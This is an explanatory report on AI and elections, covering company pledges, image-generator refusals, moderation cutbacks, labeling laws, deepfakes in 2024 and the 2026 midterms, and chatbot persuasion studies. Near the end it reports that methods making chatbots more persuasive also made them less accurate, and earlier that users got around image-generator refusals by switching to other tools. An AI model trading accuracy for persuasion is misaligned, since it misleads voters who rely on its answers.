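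A year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the pledges with what the companies reported. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average the companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

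The replies varied in substance. Google described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation and named no specific measures. The low response to the last request may partly reflect its timing, since the Brennan Center wrote to Amazon's press office on December 18 and asked for an answer before January 16. A larger problem is that the accord provided for no audit and set no common measures, so even the fullest replies were the companies' own accounts.

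Google has since extended SynthID through partnerships with Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). This is the kind of technical cooperation the accord promised. But a shared watermark identifies AI content, not the deceptive content that the proposed clearinghouse would have identified.

### Refusals by image generators

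AI firms also tried to stop users from making fakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden in the month before the 2024 election. Meta reported that its image generator refused 590,000 requests over the same period.

These figures count requests, and many users probably wanted a joke or a harmless picture rather than to deceive anyone. One person could also try repeatedly. The companies did not say how many similar requests succeeded. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested four image generators, including OpenAI's, and obtained misleading election images in 41% of its attempts. Users whom ChatGPT refused could also turn to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which readily produced images of Trump and Kamala Harris from August 2024. OpenAI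 loosened its own restrictions on images of public figures in March 2025.

### Moderators and fact-checkers

Barrett and his co-authors thought social media companies had done content moderation "on the cheap" by using contractors in low-wage countries. They wanted platforms to double or triple the number of moderators, employ them directly and assign each market people who knew its language and culture.

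In October 2024 TikTok laid off hundreds of employees, many of them in Malaysia, as it shifted moderation toward AI. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them.

The authors judged Meta the best of the large platforms on fact-checking because it funded more than 90 outside groups. They wanted Meta to end its exemption for politicians, and they wanted the other companies to spend more. Instead, on January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The program closed there in April, though Meta kept it in other countries at the time.

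Meta replaced professional fact-checking with Community Notes, based on X's program. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This protects against control by one political side, but it can leave a false claim without a note when opinion divides along party lines, as it often does over election fraud. Professional fact-checkers can publish a finding without such agreement, and they have time to interview people and examine documents.

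### Slowing posts and preparing for a crisis

The authors borrowed the idea of a circuit breaker from stock exchanges, which pause trading during a panic. A platform would briefly stop recommending a fast-spreading post while staff checked its source and, for a few harmful categories, its accuracy. They also suggested limits on resharing. Leaked Meta research had found that users were four times more likely to be seeing misinformation when they saw a reshare of a reshare than when they saw links or photos in general.

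Meta limited amplification more bluntly, announcing in February 2024 that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts users did not follow, unless users opted in. The policy reduced the reach of accurate and false posts alike, without checking which were which. Meta reversed it in January 2025.

Meta also abandoned interstitial warnings, which Barrett and his co-authors favored. These warnings cover a post until the user clicks through. Researchers at Princeton and Cornell had found that people rarely notice small labels but do notice interstitial warnings and sometimes change their behavior. Meta had placed them over posts that fact-checkers had debunked. When it ended its US fact-checking program, it said it would use a much less obtrusive label instead.

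The 2024 report called for plans to bring in extra staff and make recommendation systems favor reliable news during a crisis like the attack on the Capitol. Google paused US election ads after the polls closed in November 2024, and Meta extended its pre-election ban on new political ads for several days. Trump won and Harris conceded, so the aftermath did not test whether the platforms could handle another January 6. Neither Meta nor YouTube restored its old rules against false claims about the 2020 election before the 2024 vote. In September 2025, YouTube offered creators it had banned under those rules a way to return.

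### The requests to governments

Barrett and his co-authors asked governments to enforce existing laws online, protect election workers, strengthen the Federal Trade Commission, require more transparency from technology companies, and fund research. They expected Congress to pass no major legislation before the election, and it passed none. The Federal Communications Commission did apply existing law in September 2024, when it fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocall, $6 million. Contrary to the recommendation on research, the National Science Foundation canceled grants for work on misinformation in April 2025.

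### Labeling in late 2026

The labeling duty in the European Union's AI Act took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), although lawmakers had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due the same day. AI providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images, video and text, and professional users of AI systems must disclose deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

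Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks. Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this grace period has now expired. About 190 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

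European law thus requires much of the labeling Barrett and his co-authors wanted, including for text. But the required marks are machine-readable rather than visible to voters, and the duty to add them falls on the makers of AI systems, not on the platforms that host the results. To address that gap, California passed an amendment in 2025 under which large platforms are due to begin showing users the provenance data in files in January 2027.

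Twenty-six US states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) studied 12,977 candidates and found no overall link between these laws and the amount of AI content that campaigns produced. Federal candidates in states with such laws used modestly less AI content, but the study does not show that the laws caused the difference.

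The researchers also examined 505 posts on X whose images their software had flagged as AI-generated, and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform on any of them. But many of these images may have been ordinary photographs that needed no label. In a validation test, the software wrongly flagged about one in ten images that were not AI-generated, which is higher than the 6% of the campaigns' images it flagged. Most of the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so an undisclosed AI image is not necessarily illegal.

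Commercial advertising shows a similar lack of disclosure. Resemble AI flagged 3,379 Facebook and Instagram ad files as containing AI media, and only two disclosed it, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from such findings.

Meta has begun to penalize creators who do not disclose their use of AI. On August 31, 2026, Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers who did not label their accounts, as Bell reported in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (2026). On December 2, the day the European grace period ended, Meta extended this approach to realistic AI images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Meta will limit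 the reach of unlabeled posts it detects and stop recommending repeat offenders to new users. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding a label or winning a review.

### Deliberate deceivers

Someone trying to deceive voters has little reason to label a fake, and can avoid an automatic label by using a generator that adds no mark, taking a screenshot to remove the metadata, or editing real footage without AI. Detection is not yet reliable either. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them. Barrett and his co-authors expected forgers to try to evade the protections, so they asked for better detection as well as labels.

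Labels can still help when the person using a fake to deceive others did not make it. Someone might use a mainstream tool to make a satirical AI image of a candidate, and a stranger might then repost it as news. If the label survives, people who see the repost can learn that the image is AI-generated. But at the rates Indicator found, many AI images carry no label, and a voter who has learned to look for one may take its absence as a sign that an image is real.

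### Removal and free expression

Barrett and his co-authors repeated the 2019 proposal that platforms remove provably false content from users' feeds. Platforms are legally free to do this. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression protected by the First Amendment. Governments have less freedom to restrict false content, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Harris campaign ad with a cloned voice, had challenged the law.

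A lawful removal can still silence someone who was right or was joking. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes. That figure covers every kind of violation, and Meta gave it while defending its decision to moderate less. But even a much lower rate would mean many wrongful removals on a service of Facebook's size. The archive and the right of appeal in Barrett's 2019 plan would reduce the harm, though an appeal that succeeds after Election Day comes too late for a post about the vote.

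The report's own example shows how hard it is to decide which claims are provably false. It put the claim that Biden "was not legitimately elected" in that category. Evidence can refute a claim that machines switched votes in a particular county, but "legitimately" can also express a judgment about whether the rules were fair. The report's advice on labeling was also inconsistent. One recommendation would let platforms either label or remove false claims about the 2020 election, while the next said that labeling was not enough. The case for removal is strongest for false voting dates and polling places, because officials can settle the facts quickly and a voter who believes the falsehood may lose the chance to vote.

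## What happened in the 2024 elections, compared with the warnings

In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris, Barrett said that this had not been "the AI election." Generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters," he said, as Tuquero reported in *‘Not the AI election’* (2024) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. His view fits the 2024 report's ranking of social media above AI. He also conceded much of what the economist Patrick Warren had told him in 2019, that deceivers don't need deepfakes.

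### Deepfakes of candidates

The devastating late-campaign deepfake that Barrett had worried about in 2019 did not appear in 2024 either. The biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks did not depend on AI. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and AI-made pictures of animals spread after the rumor was already famous. A widely shared video of Harris had been slowed to make her seem to slur her words, as had a video of Nancy Pelosi in 2019.

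Trump also posted AI-made images suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, along with a fabricated picture of Swift endorsing him. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that anyone could have added an endorsement to a photograph of Swift with ordinary editing software, and that two of the images Trump shared were real pictures of a supporter. Swift endorsed Harris the following month and cited the false endorsement as a reason for making her choice public.

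Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who tracks political deepfakes, thought they had been fairly effective at stirring up partisan hostility, for example by showing Harris as a communist or Trump as a criminal. If he is right, the deepfakes had a real effect, but it was different from making voters believe in an event that never happened.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The clearest case of AI-made deception about voting was the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, which went out two days before New Hampshire's primary and told voters to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, the consultant behind it, hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which the magician said took 20 minutes and cost $1.

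The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls less than three weeks later. The commission fined Kramer $6 million, and he also faced felony charges of voter suppression in New Hampshire (13, according to Tuquero). He said he had wanted to warn people about AI, and his lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

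Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner, but nobody knows how many people it kept at home. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. Still, the case bears out the report's warning that AI would let people with few resources try this kind of deception. No wave of imitations followed, and Schiff saw no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places.

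### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Barrett warned in 2019 about the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence as fake, and politicians clearly tried this in 2024. In August, Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated the crowd at a Harris rally near Detroit. In September, CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a pornography forum years earlier. Robinson blamed AI, an explanation that one expert called "nearly impossible."

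Robinson lost by about 15 percentage points despite the excuse, though he had been behind before the story broke. Neither case shows how many people believed the denial. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 experts still feared that voters would start doubting what was real.

### Foreign operations

Clint Watts of Microsoft had expected any Russian "October surprise" to be a deepfake, but the Russians hired actors instead. In one video, a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Analysts traced it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, which used similar methods in videos meant to undermine trust in the vote in Pennsylvania and Georgia.

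In late September 2024 the Foreign Malign Influence Center, a US intelligence office, said AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. To threaten the election, foreign operatives would have had to get around the restrictions on AI tools, avoid detection, and reach the right people. The report's general warning about Russia was correct, but Watts's guess about the method was wrong, at least for 2024.

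Later operations have relied more on AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Legitimate outlets published some of the work. The operation closely resembled the Iranian one that FireEye exposed in 2019, except that the operatives no longer had to write the text themselves.

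### India and Taiwan

In India, AI added to existing political messaging, roughly as Barrett and his co-authors had described. A trader in Jaipur told NPR (2024) that friends forwarded him AI-generated memes. But someone used ordinary editing to make the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict a victory for Narendra Modi, cutting the word "not" out of a real speech. One Indian fact-checking organization reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes.

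For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people about how AI had changed political communication. In Taiwan, from December 2023 to January 2024, around the presidential election, they spoke mostly to fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, in June 2024, they also interviewed political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made AI political content. In both places, fact-checkers and officials had expected AI to be used mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but they saw few of them. Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and much of the material praised a candidate.

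In an extreme example of openly artificial promotion, Indonesia's Golkar party released a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates.

Interviews can reveal uses of AI that a list of known deepfakes would miss. Some interviewees described AI rewording the same message many times so that the copies seemed to come from different people, which can make an opinion look more common than it is. But the researchers found their interviewees through expert advice and referrals, so the study can't be used to estimate how common each practice was. Consultants also have a reason not to describe their own work as deceptive.

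### How much AI content there was

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and, if so, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases, including a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make with actors, editors or impersonators. One video in the database turned out to have been made with a hired actor rather than AI.

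WIRED's list was limited to cases somebody had noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing, though they note that the German Marshall Fund listed a similar number, 133. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content among the falsehoods it documented about the US election. That comparison depends less on having a complete list, but it is based on the number of items, not how many people saw them.

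The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, identified 27 viral AI-generated items during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected European elections, VICE reported. Counting only viral items reasonably leaves out fakes that few people saw, but it also leaves out fakes that circulated in private messages or in a single town.

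Meta said AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. The figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognize as AI, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low number.

A database at Purdue includes posts by ordinary users as well as campaigns, and had just under 500 examples going back to 2017. The researchers judged satire to be the most common purpose, followed by harming someone's reputation and then entertainment. But a satirical image can still fool someone who sees it without its original caption.

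Chen and colleagues produced a much larger estimate by using an AI model to classify images in X posts about the US presidential election. They concluded that about 12% were AI-generated, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues, who also give the method's false positive rate as 6.5%. If that means the model wrongly flagged 6.5% of genuine images, the true share would be closer to 6%. Even 12% is compatible with Meta's figure, because most AI images, such as jokes, decorations and flattering portraits, are not falsehoods that a fact-checker would rate.

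None of these studies can show an effect on votes. To do that, researchers would have to compare the votes of people who saw a fake with the votes of otherwise similar people who did not.

### Why AI seemed to matter so little

Barrett, Kapoor and Narayanan think AI was unnecessary. As Warren had argued, believers do not need a realistic fake, and Kapoor and Narayanan add that people who disagree will resist even a good one. This explains the large number of cheap fakes well. But the estimate of a few hundred dollars is for a single item. Someone who wants a thousand variations in six languages saves far more by using AI, and Daepp and colleagues thought the main danger was that kind of efficiency, not realism.

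Schiff gives some of the credit to safeguards. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, Meta required political advertisers to disclose AI, and OpenAI banned the use of its tools for campaigning. He believes bans, detection and public awareness all mattered, but there is little evidence for this. PolitiFact found that Meta's image generator readily produced pictures that supported the pet-eating story, and the study of state laws by Gueorguieva and colleagues provides little support for his view. Safeguards may have pushed deceivers toward cheap fakes, but these had already dominated in 2020, before most of the safeguards existed.

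In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that influencing voters is hard with any technology. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. AI fakes face the same difficulties, starting with getting people to look at them. This explanation has the best experimental support of the four. It applies less well to lies about how to vote, such as a wrong election date, because they can work without changing anyone's opinion of a candidate.

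Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, reject the confident verdicts on both sides. They spent months building an archive of AI use in US political communication and collected 71 examples. Political consultants submitted very few, perhaps because voters dislike AI. Meta's and Google's ad libraries label AI content on screen, but the data that researchers can download lacked those labels, so the team had to check the ads by hand for a small line of gray text. They want the companies to add a yes-or-no field for AI to that data.

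Their objection is strongest for local races and private messages. A fake that changed the result of a county commission race could easily be missing from every database. One that changed the result of a presidential election would probably have reached a very large audience, and reporters and fact-checkers were looking for such fakes.

### The case against the platforms

A small role for AI does not prove the 2024 report's other claim, that the platforms' retreat from moderation was the greater danger, because both effects could have been small. If voters are as hard to influence as Simon and Altay believe, that applies to false posts as well as deepfakes. They cite an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or views of the candidates. The experiment tested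 ads rather than viral falsehoods, but its result is a reason not to assume that widely shared posts change votes.

It is also unclear what stricter moderation would have prevented. Trump repeatedly claimed that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote, and in an October 2024 poll more than half of Americans said they were worried about noncitizens voting. PolitiFact treated the poll as a sign that the repetition had worked. But Trump made the claim in speeches and interviews as well as online, and the poll does not isolate the effect of his posts or show how many people were already worried.

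A proper test would compare how far similar falsehoods spread, and what effects they had, under the old rules and the new ones. Researchers would need platform data for this, and X and Facebook have cut back the tools that provided it. The report also described harms beyond votes, such as threats to election workers. Those threats matter even if they change no result, but measuring the platforms' part in them would require separate evidence.

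### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for artificial visuals. It had found 33 by May and at least 164 by September, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Xinhua reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that the count had reached 220 by October, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project considered even this an underestimate.

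Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans (Deck, 2026). The total doesn't include the cost of making the ads, and campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on conventional ads otherwise.

Some of the ads were plainly absurd. A conservative group showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, in a dress, singing a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Millions of people watched it, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Others were easier to mistake for real events. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton, much like the DeSantis campaign's fake images of Trump and Fauci. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure, according to a report described in *Political campaigns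 have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that AI-generated ads did not sway voters in the midterms. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. That is weak evidence on its own, because he might have won by more without the ads, and Republicans did badly across the country for many reasons. But the midterms make it harder to explain AI's small effect in 2024 by how little people used it. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

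The candidates' own campaign material changed more gradually. Gueorguieva and colleagues detected AI in 7.6% of the campaigns' text samples from 2023 to 2025, a slightly higher share than for images. Campaigns for the US House and state legislatures used significantly more AI in 2025 than in 2024, and challengers used somewhat more than incumbents.

### Chatbots

The strongest evidence that AI can change political opinions comes from conversations with chatbots, not from deepfakes. Hause Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. In experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. In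 a *Science* study with nearly 77,000 British participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Simon and Altay had already raised the main objection to earlier experiments of this kind. In those experiments, researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot, whereas a campaign would have to persuade voters to start a conversation and continue it. When Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, reaching people this way cost more than conventional campaigning.

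*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Users asked for facts much more often than for advice on whom to support. Many more people came across AI without looking for it. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary.

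AI answers can mislead voters even when no one intends to deceive them. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, tested AI answers about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Most types of answer were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, and accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.
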